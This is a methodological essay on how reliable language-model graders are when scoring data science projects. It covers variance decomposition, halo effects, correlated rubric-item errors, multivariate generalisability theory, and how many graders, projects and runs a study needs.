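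Differences in the spread of scores also explain part of the contrast between Messing's two experiments. Since 94 per cent of the safety verdicts were "safe", their total variance is only about .94 × .06 = .056. The interaction is 43.9 per cent of that, which gives a standard deviation of about .16 on a scale from 0 to 1. For the ideology ratings, the interaction has a standard deviation of .39 on a scale that spans four points, or about 10 per cent of the scale. As a fraction of the scale, disagreement about individual responses was roughly one and a half times as large in the safety experiment as in the ideology experiment, although its share of the variance was more than three times as large.

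### Whether there is an official answer

Messing suggests that graders agree when answers are verifiable and disagree when the concept being judged is ambiguous, but calls this an emerging pattern that needs more evidence. The ideology ratings don't fit the pattern very well, because how conservative a text sounds is surely a matter of judgement, yet the graders' severity accounted for very little of the variance.

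Lin provides better evidence by changing the rubric while keeping the questions and answers the same. The test used the twelve questions with the most detailed guidance. Removing the scoring criteria and leaving only the official answer barely changed the reliability of one reading, from .880 with the full rubric to .888. Removing the official answer as well lowered reliability to .628 and raised the average score by 7 per cent of full marks.

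The narrower spread of the writers' scores explains only part of that fall. Without the official answer, the differences between their scores on the median question shrank to 68 per cent of their original size. According to the formula, this would reduce reliability from .880 to about .77. For reliability to fall to .628, the variance due to disagreement and noise would also have to double. The calculation is rough, because the 68 per cent comes from the few questions that separated the writers clearly, but it suggests that an official answer makes graders agree more.

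The effect of withholding the official answer depended on whether a grader could work out the answer itself. On a mathematics question, the scores were as spread out without the official answer as with it. On questions where a grader could only check the answer against the key, the spread without the key fell to about a third of what it was with it. This is somewhat encouraging for data science, where a grader with access to the data and code could recalculate many of the results, although a grader that only reads the paper has nothing to check them against.

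An official answer can also leave part of the mark undecided. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) had three examiners and 26 language models grade the same 15 answers to questions in the style of the Thai bar exam, using the official answers and marking rules. For ten answers, the rules settled the mark and the graders agreed closely. The other five came from a question where the rules didn't say how to treat a correct conclusion that omits the decisive section of the law. Two examiners gave such answers 6 to 8 points out of 10, and the third gave them 1 or 2.

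On these disputed answers, 22 of the 26 models scored in or near the two examiners' range, and none consistently scored in the third's. A variance decomposition of the models' scores alone would therefore show fairly little disagreement, even though the mark was open to two interpretations.

### How different the graders are

Lin's six graders were two models, each run at three levels of effort, so a small grader share is not surprising. Lin later added two stronger models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, also at three levels of effort. The twelve graders' average scores still ranged only from .845 to .889 of full marks.

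Differences in severity are easier to compare between studies as a percentage of the scale than as a share of variance, because a share of variance also depends on how much the answers differ. By this measure, graders differed more in severity in Sunkavalli's study and in Hughes and Alexander's than in Lin's. The standard deviation of severity is about 1.3 per cent of the scale among Lin's four models, after averaging the three effort levels for each model. It is 6.4 per cent among Sunkavalli's twelve graders and about 8 per cent between the two graders that Hughes and Alexander used for student projects.

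The official answers in Lin's study seem a more likely explanation for the difference than Sunkavalli's wider range of models, which included small and cheap ones from several companies. Six of Sunkavalli's twelve models were Claude models, and these six alone have a severity variance of about 2,000, half that of the full panel. Using a single company's models would therefore not have made Sunkavalli's result resemble Lin's. The exams, languages and models also differed between the studies, so a cleaner test would have Sunkavalli's panel grade Lin's questions with and without the official answers.

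Graders of similar ability don't necessarily agree more. In a smaller follow-up to the safety experiment, Messing compared the original graders, which varied in ability, with three leading commercial models. The interaction made up 60.6 per cent of the variance for the leading models and 23.8 per cent for the original graders. But the original graders' share was 43.9 per cent in the main experiment, so the figure can change by 20 percentage points with the same graders. The follow-up doesn't establish that stronger models disagree more, but it also doesn't support the idea that weak models cause most of the disagreement.

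Studies also disagree on whether severity varies more among LLM graders than among trained people. Sunkavalli had eleven LLMs grade English essays that two trained raters had already marked. On each of four sets of essays, the two raters' averages differed by no more than about 1 per cent of the scale, while the models' averages spanned 15 to 33 per cent of it. A range grows with the number of graders, but the models' standard deviation was also 8 to 15 times as large as the raters'. Song and colleagues instead found more variance in severity among people than among AI graders. Each comparison relies on only two human raters, who might happen to be unusually similar or unusually different.

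### Grader variance for each rubric item

Some items in a data science rubric can be checked almost mechanically, while others depend on judgement. In Hughes and Alexander's rubric, a project earns full marks for data tables if its data section contains a table of summary statistics. A program could check most of that, and could also check whether a project has a test suite, but there is no comparable test for the quality of a discussion.

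If an agreed answer reduces disagreement, graders should differ less on the checkable items than on the discussion. A single grader share for the whole rubric would hide that difference, so it is better to report grader variance separately for each item. This recommendation is an inference from studies of exams and essays, because none of the studies above estimates variance components for individual rubric items in complete data science projects.

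The closest evidence comes from *DSAEval* (2026), a benchmark of 641 data science problems. GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 graded 8,314 pieces of work by 13 AI systems, scoring the reasoning, the code and the final result separately. The graders had a reference solution but could accept valid alternatives.

| Part of the work | Correlation between the graders | Average difference in points |
|---|---|---|
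| Code | .855 | 0.74 |
| Reasoning | .747 | 1.04 |
| Final result | .711 | 1.41 |

The graders agreed most about the code, which fits the prediction, since code either runs and produces the necessary output or doesn't. They agreed least about the final result, even though they had a reference solution. The result score covers numbers, figures and interpretation, and alternative approaches could earn full marks, so grading it probably takes a lot of judgement. The average difference in points is also largest for the final result, so a narrow spread of scores is not the only reason for the low correlation.

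The parts of the rubric rank differently when the graders are compared with people. Three doctoral candidates marked one system's work on all 641 problems, and their agreed scores correlated most strongly with the graders' average on the final result (.887, against .764 for code). But the average difference in points was also slightly larger for the final result than for code (.57 against .52). We would expect both if the result scores were more spread out. Anyone who ranks the parts of a rubric by correlation alone could therefore misjudge where graders disagree.

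*DSAEval* also shows how selecting graders affects the estimate. The benchmark initially had a third grader, Doubao-Seed-1.8, whose squared error against the human scores was about five times that of the other two. Dropping it was sensible for producing good scores, but the remaining correlations come from graders that had passed a check against human scores. A team that skips this check should expect more disagreement.

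Evidence from neighbouring fields is mostly similar. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) compared language-model graders with experts on 100 pairs of research plans. The models agreed with the experts in 78 to 84 per cent of cases on whether a plan addressed the requirements, but in only 50 to 66 per cent on whether its execution was clear. These figures measure agreement between models and people, and two models could agree with each other more or less often.

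For coding work, *SWE Atlas* (2026) reports substantial agreement among three graders over 1,306 judgements of single rubric items. It attributes the agreement to the rubric, in which each item covers one point and makes sense on its own. One grader repeated 510 judgements five times and gave the same verdict every time on 99.2 per cent of them.

Simpler scoring scales can also increase agreement. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a benchmark for AI systems that write research reports, agreement between people and model graders rose by about 20 percentage points when the scale changed from three levels to two. *ResearchRubrics* concludes that partial credit adds ambiguity. Some of the gain probably comes from chance agreement, because two graders guessing at random agree more often with two options than with three. A yes-or-no item also can't distinguish an adequate discussion from an excellent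 one.

An item's wording doesn't always make clear whether it is checkable. Alexander's rubric has a 10-point data item that asks for a description of the dataset and an explanation of every variable. GPT-6 Sol gave Haiku 4.5's first submissions an average of 2 points on this item, whereas Haiku 4.5 gave them 9. Many of these submissions used invented data, and a grader that didn't notice this could find the descriptions complete, so agreement on the item depended on checking where the data came from.

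Test suites have a similar problem. Alexander's rubric awards up to 4 of its 108 points (3.7 per cent) for tests. When Alexander altered one project so that its test script read the data but didn't check anything, the average score fell by 3 percentage points, close to the full value of the item. Individual graders deducted anywhere from nothing to 5 points, although differences of this size are partly noise. A program can confirm that a test file exists and count the checks in it, but somebody has to judge whether the checks are worthwhile.

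How closely graders agree on the total also depends on how many points each item is worth. In Alexander's rubric, the data, model, results, discussion and survey appendix items are worth 10 points each and make up 46 per cent of the total. Seven items worth one point each, such as citing R or saving the data as a Parquet file, make up 6 per cent. If graders agreed perfectly on the small items and poorly on the large ones, the average agreement per item could be high even though their totals differed considerably.

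A team can report the variance by item by fitting the model from the previous section to each item's scores separately. The most useful figures are the standard deviations, in points, for severity, for disagreement about particular projects and for repeated runs. A reliability coefficient can accompany them but shouldn't replace them, because on an easy item it will be low or undefined even if the graders agree. In Alexander's study, for example, three of the seven AI systems earned full marks for the Parquet file on all their first submissions. The scores for those submissions don't vary, so a coefficient calculated from them alone would be undefined, even though the graders agree perfectly.

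## Rubric items that depend on one another

Fitting a separate model to each rubric item shows which items graders disagree about, but not whether their errors on different items go in the same direction. A grader that scores one item too high may also score the others too high, and then the errors add up in the total instead of cancelling out. But scores on two items can also be correlated for reasons unrelated to the grader, so a correlation doesn't prove that the grading is wrong.

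### Shared failures, double counting and halo

If a bug stops a project's paper from rendering, its figures never appear. In Hughes and Alexander's rubric, the results figures, captions and cross-references are worth 7 of the 45 points, and the project could lose all 7. This is a **shared failure**, in which one real fault would lead any careful grader to mark down several items.

The lost points are informative for someone deciding whether to use the project. When comparing AI systems, however, a bug that affects one project in ten is part of the chance variation among a system's projects, and the dependence between items increases that variation. If the three items (worth 4, 2 and 1 points) fail together in 10 per cent of projects, their combined score has a variance of .1 × .9 × 7² = 4.4 points squared. If each item failed in 10 per cent of projects independently of the others, the variance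 would be .1 × .9 × (4² + 2² + 1²) = 1.9. The average loss is the same in both cases, but the team needs more than twice as many projects to estimate it equally precisely when the items fail together.

**Double counting** happens when two items reward the same feature. A paragraph about how police reports become rows in a crime dataset could earn points for both measurement and data description. Both marks may be correct, but the paragraph then has more influence on the total than the rubric's author intended. If the grader misjudges the paragraph, the error also affects both marks.

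**Halo** is the effect of a grader's overall impression on its scores for separate items. A grader might give a statistical model full marks because the README is tidy and the figures look good, when it would have criticised the same model in a poorly presented paper. This dependence comes from the grader, so it counts as error.

A variance decomposition can only partly separate these sources of dependence. Shared failures and double-counted features affect every grader's scores, so they appear as covariance between projects' universe scores on different items. One grader's own halo appears as covariance between errors. But if every grader gives polished projects too many points on every item, the decomposition counts that shared halo as a real difference between projects.

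The remedies also differ. A team could deduct points for a rendering failure only once and mark the captions from the source code. It could merge two items that reward the same paragraph. Neither change would do much about halo, which depends on how the grader reads and scores the project.

### Correlated errors in a total

Stanford AIMS Lab builds its variance decomposition on the rule that independent effects add. For a rubric total, that rule holds only if the errors on different items are uncorrelated. Suppose there are k items, each with error variance v, and the errors on any two items have a correlation of c. The total then contains k variances, and each of the k(k − 1) ordered pairs of items contributes a covariance of cv:

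error variance of the total = kv + k(k − 1)cv = kv[1 + (k − 1)c]

The table applies this to 17 items with v = .06. The coefficient in the fourth column assumes that the projects' universe scores have a standard deviation of 3 points. The last column shows how many items with independent errors would give an equally precise average.

| Error correlation | Error variance | Typical error in points | Generalisability | Equivalent independent items |
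|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.02 | 1.0 | .90 | 17 |
| .1 | 2.65 | 1.6 | .77 | 6.5 |
| .3 | 5.92 | 2.4 | .60 | 2.9 |

Even a correlation of .1 more than doubles the error variance, because 17 items form 136 pairs. An analyst who added up the items' error variances and left out the covariances would get 1.02 in every row. Adding items to the rubric doesn't solve the problem, because the error variance of the average item score can never fall below cv.

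Trained human raters also make correlated errors. In the Norwegian writing data that Huebner and colleagues analyse, two raters scored 419 texts on eight scales, such as organisation, vocabulary and spelling. The residuals, which combine disagreement about particular texts with noise, correlate only about .17 on average between scales. But the eight residual variances sum to 1.50, and the covariances add 1.86. The error variance of the unweighted total is therefore 3.36, more than twice what it would be if the errors were independent. Including the covariances lowers the generalisability coefficient for one rater from .96 to .92. The drop is small because the texts varied so much in quality.

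Errors can also be negatively correlated. If a project doesn't explain its variables, a grader might wrongly deduct the points from the measurement item instead of the data item. The measurement score is then too low and the data score too high, but the total is right. This matters to a team that gives feedback on individual items, even if its totals are reliable.

The formula assumes that every pair of items has the same error correlation. An analyst can model this by adding to the item-level model a single term for the call, with variance cv, which leaves (1 − c)v as separate noise for each item. In a real rubric, errors on captions are probably more correlated with errors on figures than with errors on tests, and one shared term can't represent that.

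### One covariance matrix for each source

Multivariate generalisability theory lets every pair of items have its own covariance. It treats the rubric items as a fixed set and gives each one its own version of the earlier model. For two items,

X₁(p,g,r) = μ₁ + ν₁(p) + ν₁(g) + ν₁(pg) + ν₁(r)

X₂(p,g,r) = μ₂ + ν₂(p) + ν₂(g) + ν₂(pg) + ν₂(r)

Each source of variation now has a matrix, with the items' variance components on the diagonal and the covariances between items off the diagonal. The covariance in the project matrix is positive if projects that deserve high marks on one item tend to deserve them on the other. In the grader matrix, it is positive if graders that are severe on one item tend to be severe on the other. The covariance in the interaction matrix reflects a grader's lasting tendency to overrate or underrate a particular project on both items. The covariance in the run matrix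 reflects errors that affect both items in one reading but would not recur in the next.

An analyst can estimate the covariances with ordinary software by fitting the model three times: to the first item, to the second, and to their sum. For any source,

covariance = (component for the sum − component for item 1 − component for item 2) / 2

Suppose a team does this for results figures, worth 4 points, and captions, worth 2, with one call for the whole rubric. These components are invented:

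| Source | Figures | Captions | Covariance | Sum of the two items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project | .80 | .25 | .30 | 1.65 |
| Grader | .10 | .04 | .05 | .24 |
| Project × grader | .20 | .10 | .06 | .42 |
| Run | .12 | .08 | .04 | .28 |

The project component for the sum is .80 + .25 + 2 × .30 = 1.65, and the other rows work the same way. For one grader and one run, the relative error variance is .42 + .28 = .70, and the absolute error variance also includes the graders' .24:

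1.65 / (1.65 + .70) = .70  (generalisability)

1.65 / (1.65 + .94) = .64  (dependability)

If the analyst kept the covariance between projects but assumed that the errors were independent, the coefficients would be .77 and .72.

For other designs, the analyst divides each error matrix by the number of graders or readings, just as with single components:

Σ(δ) = Σ(pg) / n(g) + Σ(r) / (n(g) × n(r))  (relative)

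Σ(Δ) = Σ(g) / n(g) + Σ(δ)  (absolute)

The total may also weight the items differently. With weights w₁ and w₂, the variance from any source is

w₁²σ₁² + w₂²σ₂² + 2w₁w₂σ₁₂

In matrix notation this is w′Σw. Yin (2004) uses this form for a test with six subjects in *A Multivariate Generalizability Analysis of the Multistate Bar Examination*. If the team counts the captions twice, the project component becomes .80 + 4 × .25 + 4 × .30 = 3.00 and the relative error variance becomes 1.44. The generalisability coefficient falls from .70 to .68 because the captions are the less reliable item.

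A team that always uses the same rubric and weights can find the reliability of the total score without these matrices, because the variance components of the totals already include every covariance between items. The matrices are useful if the team wants to change the weights, drop an item, report scores for parts of the rubric or find out which items share errors.

They also require a lot of data. Seventeen items have 136 covariances for each source, and with six graders, every covariance in the grader matrix is estimated with five degrees of freedom. Some estimates will take impossible values. For example, dividing Huebner and colleagues' covariance between organisation and sentence construction by the two standard deviations gives a correlation of 1.02, although they report 1.00. Summing the items within each of the rubric's six groups before the analysis would leave 15 covariances per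 source.

If the object of measurement is the AI system, the analyst needs separate covariance matrices for systems and for projects within systems. A rendering bug that affects projects at random adds to the covariance in the projects matrix, which increases the error in each system's average. A system that almost never produces a working paper would also raise the covariance in the systems matrix.

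### When the items stand for a larger domain

The calculations above treat the rubric as fixed, which suits a claim about how projects score on this rubric. A team that wants to say which AI system is better at data science makes a broader claim. A statistician and a journal editor would probably write different rubrics for the same assignment, and a system might do better on one than on the other. If either rubric would have been acceptable, the items are a sample from a larger domain, and variation in scores due to which items the author happened to write counts as error.

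For projects, this adds the project-by-item component to relative error, after dividing it by the number of items:

σ²(pi) / n(i)

Absolute error also includes σ²(i) / n(i), since a rubric with harder items lowers every project's percentage. To compare AI systems, the team would add the system-by-item component instead, because a system's strengths on particular items would persist across all its projects.

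In the Norwegian data, Huebner and colleagues find a dependability of .95 when they treat the eight scales as fixed and .89 when they treat them as a sample, using the same scores. The interaction between students and scales contributes .16 / 8 = .02, which counts as universe-score variance if the scales are fixed and as error if they are sampled. Treating the scales as a sample also adds .15 / 8 = .02 to the error for differences in the scales' difficulty. They argue that the choice depends on the claim being made, because teachers of a first language and teachers of a second might need different scales, but a conclusion about writing in general would have to hold for both.

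Yin's analysis of the American bar examination compromises by treating the exam's subjects as fixed and the questions within them as a sample. This fits the exam because each version has 200 new multiple-choice questions, but always 33 or 34 in each of the same six subjects. A team could similarly keep reproducibility, presentation, analysis, graphs, referencing and writing as fixed groups, and treat the items in each group as a sample of those it could have written.

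Treating the items as fixed seems reasonable for the presentation group, because title, abstract and introduction make up most of what anyone would mean by presentation. It is less convincing for measurement, data and discussion, which are only three of many possible items about the quality of an analysis.

Dividing by the number of items also assumes that each item adds new information about the domain. If two items reward the same paragraph, or several depend on whether the paper renders, a project's unexpected strengths and weaknesses will be correlated across items, and the factor 1 + (k − 1)c will apply to this source of error too. Splitting one criterion into five similar ones would appear to improve the rubric's coverage without testing anything new.

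### One call or separate calls

Yin calls a facet "linked" if the same condition applies to every category of a test, and covariances between categories exist only for linked facets. Bar exam candidates are linked because each answers questions in all six subjects, but the questions aren't linked, since each belongs to a single subject.

A grader can score the whole rubric in one call or each item in a separate call. With one call, the run is linked across items because a single reading produces all the scores. The language model also generates each score from text that includes the scores it has already given. With separate calls, the runs are not linked, and the run matrix should have no covariances.

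In the two-item example, separate calls would reduce the run component of the sum from .28 to .20 and raise the generalisability coefficient from .70 to .73. If the team averages three runs, the coefficients are .76 with single calls and .77 with separate calls. The difference almost disappears because averaging reduces the run error under either method.

Separate calls don't remove the covariances in the grader and interaction matrices. If a grader is severe in general, or scores one project low because of its style, the same tendency can appear in each call. In the example, the interaction component stays at .42 however the team divides or repeats the calls, and only adding graders reduces it. The example assumes that nothing else changes, but in practice a different calling method makes a new grader, so the team should estimate all the matrices again.

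Sunkavalli tested scoring each competency in a separate call on the Brazilian exam essays, which graders score on five competencies. Sunkavalli measures halo as the average correlation between competencies that remains after a statistical model accounts for the essay, the grader and the competency. When six inexpensive language models scored 125 essays with separate calls, the median correlation fell from .31 to .16, and the correlation fell for five of the six models.

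If the errors on 17 rubric items had these correlations and each item's error variance stayed the same, the error variance of the total would fall by about 40 per cent, which is probably optimistic. A correlation can also fall because each item has become noisier while the shared error has stayed the same, so a team repeating the test would also need to compare the covariances. Sunkavalli added this experiment after the planned analysis and treats it as exploratory. The remaining .16 is about what we would expect if each grader had a lasting opinion of each essay, but some of it could have other causes.

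It is unclear whether language models show more halo than trained human raters. In Sunkavalli's planned comparison, the average residual correlation was .26 for twelve models on the Brazilian essays and .15 for human raters on two sets of English essays. The difference only just exceeded the preset margin of .10, and the models and human raters marked different essays on different scales.

Sunkavalli then had eleven models mark the English essays on the same scales as the people, and the result reversed:

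| Essays | Median of the models | First human rater | Second human rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | .19 | .36 | .47 |
| Set 8 | .37 | .53 | .59 |

No model showed more halo than the more halo-prone human rater on either set. But the human raters' correlations rose from between .00 and .26 when Sunkavalli analysed their marks alone to between .36 and .59 when the models' marks were included. This is probably because the estimate of each essay's quality then came mostly from the models, so a person who disagreed with them about an essay would differ from that estimate on every scale. Sunkavalli commissioned the second comparison only after seeing the first, and considers the question unresolved.

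Other researchers recommend scoring each criterion in a separate call. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) presents a free grading program that does this by default, partly to limit halo. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the same researchers had three inexpensive language models score 5,003 response-criterion pairs from seven benchmarks, once with separate calls and once with the whole rubric in a single call. The method changed some of the accuracy figures but none of the main conclusions. That result is useful for a team that cares about single items, but two methods can be equally accurate on each item and still differ in how far their errors accumulate in a total score.

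Separate calls cost more, but the cost rises more slowly than the number of calls, particularly if the provider discounts recently processed text, because most of each request is the same project. A team could also make one call for each of the six groups of items. Errors could then correlate within a group, but between groups they would correlate only through the grader's lasting tendencies.

### Criteria that move together

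Several studies of chatbot evaluation have found that language models barely distinguish between criteria. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) had four models compare chatbot answers with a baseline on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. Each model scored all five criteria in one call, and most pairs of criteria had rank correlations above .93. Scoring the criteria one at a time changed the scores considerably but preserved the ranking of the chatbots, so Feuer and colleagues conclude that the single call did not cause the problem. They also report Cronbach's alpha for each criterion, which *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* criticises as a measure of the grader.

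*Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) had earlier found a similar pattern, with some exceptions, in 12,000 judgements by GPT-4o on the same five criteria. Correctness, completeness and style all correlated strongly with one factor, with correlations (called loadings) between .81 and .84. Safety and conciseness had loadings close to zero. GPT-4o's scores for correctness and style were therefore largely interchangeable, though it was not simply giving the same score on all five criteria.

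High correlations are weak evidence of halo, however, because good answers tend to be good in several ways. Yin found correlations between .80 and .99 among candidates' universe scores in the six subjects of the bar examination, which consists of multiple-choice questions and so has no raters whose impressions could produce halo. Sunkavalli also doesn't count raw correlations between scores as evidence of halo, because they mostly reflect real similarities between the abilities that each scale measures.

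Comparison with people who scored the same texts is more informative. *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (Hu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-3.5 with human experts on summaries of news articles. Most of the correlations among GPT-3.5's scores for fluency, coherence, relevance and consistency were considerably higher than those among the experts' scores. GPT-3.5's scores on one criterion also sometimes matched the experts' scores on a different criterion better than their scores on the same one. A review, *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), cites such results as a threat to discriminant validity, the requirement that scores with different labels measure different things.

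These graders are all old models, and newer ones may separate criteria better. A more recent study, *Inside the Scorer* (2026), examined the internal activity of 25 open-weight models as they scored essays. It identified a pattern of activity for each scoring criterion, then strengthened or weakened that pattern during scoring. For five of the six criteria, this moved scores in general, not just the score for that criterion. All 25 were base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, so the result may not carry over to commercial graders. The study also notes that the pattern could come from halo in the human ratings it relied on.

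Feuer and colleagues found a different problem when a model gives both separate scores and an overall verdict, because the scores may not account for the verdict. The scores for the five criteria explained 74 per cent of the variance in GPT-4o-mini's verdicts, but only about 10 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-32B when it did not reason first. Both data science pipelines avoid this by adding up the item scores in ordinary code.

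### Altering one feature of a project

The most direct way to look for halo is to change one feature of a project and see which scores change. If a grader reads two copies of a project that differ only in their captions, a real tendency for projects with good captions to also have good statistics can't explain a difference between the two statistics scores.

Hu and colleagues designed such a test for short texts. They took 1,000 texts and made 18 kinds of edit, such as misspelling words, swapping sentences or changing a fact. For each edit, they listed which criteria's scores should fall and which should stay the same, and had people check these expectations. They report that even GPT-4 confused criteria with one another.

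*Aspect-Guided Multi-Level Perturbation Analysis of Large Language Models in Automated Peer Review* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to 508 machine learning papers, which are closer to data science projects. GPT-4o scored each paper for contribution, soundness and presentation on a scale from 1 to 4, before and after an edit. When the edit removed important details of the method, the soundness score didn't change significantly, but the presentation score fell. Li and colleagues interpret this as GPT-4o mistaking a scientific flaw for a problem with the writing.

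The average fall in presentation rounds to zero, though, so the misplaced penalty was tiny, even if statistically significant. GPT-4o's lack of response to the edits seems more serious. Adding typing errors and disorganised text had no significant effect on any of its scores, including presentation. A grader that misses a fault can't spread the penalty to other items, so stable scores on those items are reassuring only if the targeted item's score changes.

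Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) state in *A Judge Should Know What Changed* that a valid grader must keep its verdict when an edit leaves the quality in question unchanged, and must change it when a minimal edit alters that quality. To test this for captions, the team could make one copy of each project with the captions reworded but equally informative, and another with each caption reduced to "Figure 1", "Figure 2" and so on. Only the second edit should lower the captions score.

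Before collecting any scores, the team should write down which other items' scores may legitimately change. Bare captions might lower the figures score if the rubric requires figures to make sense on their own. In that case the rubric counts the captions twice, and the grader has followed it correctly. Scores for tests, references and the reproducible workflow should stay the same. If they also fall, the likely cause is halo.

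Suppose six graders each score the original and bare-caption versions of 12 projects once, with the whole rubric in one call. This takes 144 calls and gives 72 pairs of scores for each item. If each item has a run variance of .06, the 95 per cent interval for the average change in one item is about ±.08 points. For the combined change in the other 16 items, it is ±.3 points if the items' errors are independent and ±.75 if they have a correlation of .3. The intervals would be wider if the edit affected some projects more than others. Having each grader score the original twice would show how much the scores change without an edit.

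Repeating the experiment with a separate call for each item would help identify the cause of the halo effect. If the effect on unrelated items disappears, it probably arose because the grader scored everything in one reply. If it remains, seeing a weaker project was enough to lower the other scores. Hughes and Alexander's grader received only the relevant files for each item, so a call about the tests might not include the captions. That prevents the captions from causing a halo effect, but it also prevents the grader from noticing that the tests contradict the paper.

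Alexander's alteration of a test suite, described earlier, is a small example from a real data science project. The average score fell by slightly less than the test item is worth, so there is no sign of a large general penalty. But the total doesn't show which items lost points. Graders might have deducted only part of the test item's points and taken the rest from other items, so ruling this out requires the item scores for both versions.

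Edits usually make a project worse in one respect, and a grader might score those edits correctly but still be swayed by a very polished project. For *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch created a synthetic test set of 100 chatbot conversations in which criteria deliberately conflict, such as answers that are factually wrong but read naturally. A grader that judges both accuracy and naturalness by overall quality will get at least one of them wrong. An equivalent test for data science would include well-written papers with incorrect analyses and roughly written papers with correct ones.

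## Choosing the number of graders, projects and repeated runs

Once a team has estimated its variance components, a D study lets it compare designs before paying for one. Suppose AI systems are the object of measurement, the rubric is fixed, and every grader scores every project. The relative error variance of a system's average total is then the one given earlier, and the absolute error variance adds grader severity:

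σ²(δ) = σ²(p:s)/n(p) + σ²(sg)/n(g) + σ²(pg:s)/(n(p) × n(g)) + σ²(r)/(n(p) × n(g) × n(r))  (relative)

σ²(Δ) = σ²(δ) + σ²(g)/n(g)  (absolute)

As before, n(p) is the number of projects per system, and the generalisability and dependability coefficients have the same form, with σ²(s) as the signal.

Someone comparing two systems will probably care more about the **minimum detectable difference**, the smallest gap between two averages that measurement error is unlikely to explain. Both averages contain error, so the variance of the gap is twice the relative error variance:

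MDD = 1.96 × √(2 × σ²(δ))

The 1.96 gives the usual 95 per cent level and is a little too small when there are few projects or graders. Grader severity cancels out, and Anand prefers this measure to a coefficient because the formula doesn't include the variance between systems. In Anand's data, the interval for the minimum detectable difference was about 7 per cent either side of the estimate, while the interval for the variance between systems was wider than the estimate.

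A study will miss a true gap of exactly this size about half the time, because chance makes the observed gap smaller. For an 80 per cent chance of detection, the true gap must be about 1.4 times as large. The threshold also applies to one pair of systems at a time. A leaderboard of seven systems has 21 pairs, so about one pair would appear to differ even if all seven systems were equally good.

### A worked case on the 45-point scale

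The following components are in points squared. Three echo figures from Hughes and Alexander, and the other three are assumptions.

| Component | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| System | 35 | Variance of the published system averages without GPT-4o |
| Project within system | 10 | Assumed |
| Grader | 13 | Gap between the two graders on the student projects |
| System × grader | 4 | Assumed |
| Project × grader | 2 | Assumed |
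| Run | 1 | Spread of the three readings of each AI project |

The assumed values are at least plausible. A project variance component of 10 means a standard deviation of about 3 points, which is between the rough estimates of 0.6 for Opus 4.6 and 7 for GPT-4o. The two interaction components add up to 6, which is within the range of 2.1 to 9.3 from the student projects, where the figure depends on how widely the students' scores varied.

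With five projects per system, one grader and three runs, as in the published leaderboard, the relative error variance is

10/5 + 4/1 + 2/5 + 1/15 = 6.47

and the minimum detectable difference is 1.96 × √12.93 = 7.0 points. The table compares this with other designs.

| Projects per system | Graders | Runs | Gradings per system | Generalisability | Dependability | MDD in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
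| 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 | .84 | .64 | 7.1 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 15 | .84 | .64 | 7.0 |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 15 | .91 | .82 | 5.2 |
| 20 | 1 | 1 | 20 | .88 | .66 | 6.0 |
| 20 | 3 | 1 | 60 | .95 | .85 | 3.8 |

On these assumptions, we can't tell from the published scores of 38, 37 and 35 which of the top three systems is best. Even Grok-4, with 31, is about 7 points behind the leader. The second and third readings hardly help, but dividing the same 15 gradings among three different graders lowers the minimum detectable difference to 5.2 points. Twenty projects and three graders lower it to 3.8, still more than the 3 points between first and third place. Detecting that gap would take about 21 projects from each system and six graders.

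The project component of 10 is probably too high for Opus 4.6, whose five scores were very close together. But the published design would still have a minimum detectable difference of 5.9 points between two systems whose scores didn't vary from project to project, because most of its error comes from having one grader.

The coefficients are also slightly too high because the 35 is the variance of observed averages, which already contain measurement error. Subtracting the 6.47 leaves about 28.5, which lowers the generalisability coefficient for the published design from .84 to .82. The minimum detectable difference doesn't change.

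### The ceiling with one grader

Every term in the relative error variance shrinks as the number of projects grows, except σ²(sg)/n(g). With one grader and an unlimited number of projects, only σ²(sg) is left, so

Eρ² → σ²(s) / (σ²(s) + σ²(sg)) = 35/39 = .90

MDD → 1.96 × √(2 × 4) = 5.5 points

As reliability nears its ceiling, each further gain takes many more projects. With one grader and one run, a coefficient of .85 takes 6 projects per system, .88 takes 17 and .89 takes 40. Adding projects can't raise the coefficient to .90, because the ceiling is .897. With two graders, 7 projects are enough to reach .90.

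The number of projects sets a similar limit. With five projects, even unlimited graders can't raise the coefficient above 35/37, or about .95, or reduce the minimum detectable difference below 3.9 points.

### Ceilings measured on chatbot benchmarks

Anand estimated this ceiling from about 350,000 scores on four sets of chatbot tasks, which are the equivalent of projects here. All the graders scored from 0 to 5 on the same general rubric. Three sets came from the public benchmarks MT-Bench, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2. Anand built the fourth by keeping the tasks on which a trial grader's scores differed most between systems.

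The first two columns give the highest generalisability coefficient one grader could reach, depending on which graders count as acceptable. The last column gives the minimum detectable difference with 30 tasks, one grader and one run, based on all nine graders.

| Tasks | Ceiling, nine mixed graders | Ceiling, six current graders | MDD, 0–5 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | .600 | .798 | 0.63 |
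| AlpacaEval 2 | .706 | .829 | 0.58 |
| Screened tasks | .746 | .929 | 1.24 |
| Arena-Hard | .792 | .918 | 0.71 |

Three of the four task sets reach the conventional standard of .8 with the six current models, but none do with the nine graders, which include a deliberately weak model and an outdated one. MT-Bench, the fourth set, falls just short with the six, but its interval runs from .68 to .87, so its true ceiling could be above or below .8. Anand treats the six-model result as the main one because a team choosing graders today would pick similar models.

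The minimum detectable differences are between 12 and 25 per cent of the scale, and the 7.0 points in the worked case are 16 per cent. Many published improvements are smaller. Anand converted 60 claimed improvements to the same 0–5 scale and found a median of 0.28 points. Seventeen of them were on MT-Bench, and all 17 were below that benchmark's minimum detectable difference, which is 0.54 points even with all 80 tasks.

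That comparison is somewhat strict because it uses the nine-grader estimates. If only the system-by-grader component changed, using the six current graders would lower the threshold for 80 tasks to roughly 0.4 points, and some of the 17 improvements might exceed it. An improvement below the threshold may also be real, but the study can't show it.

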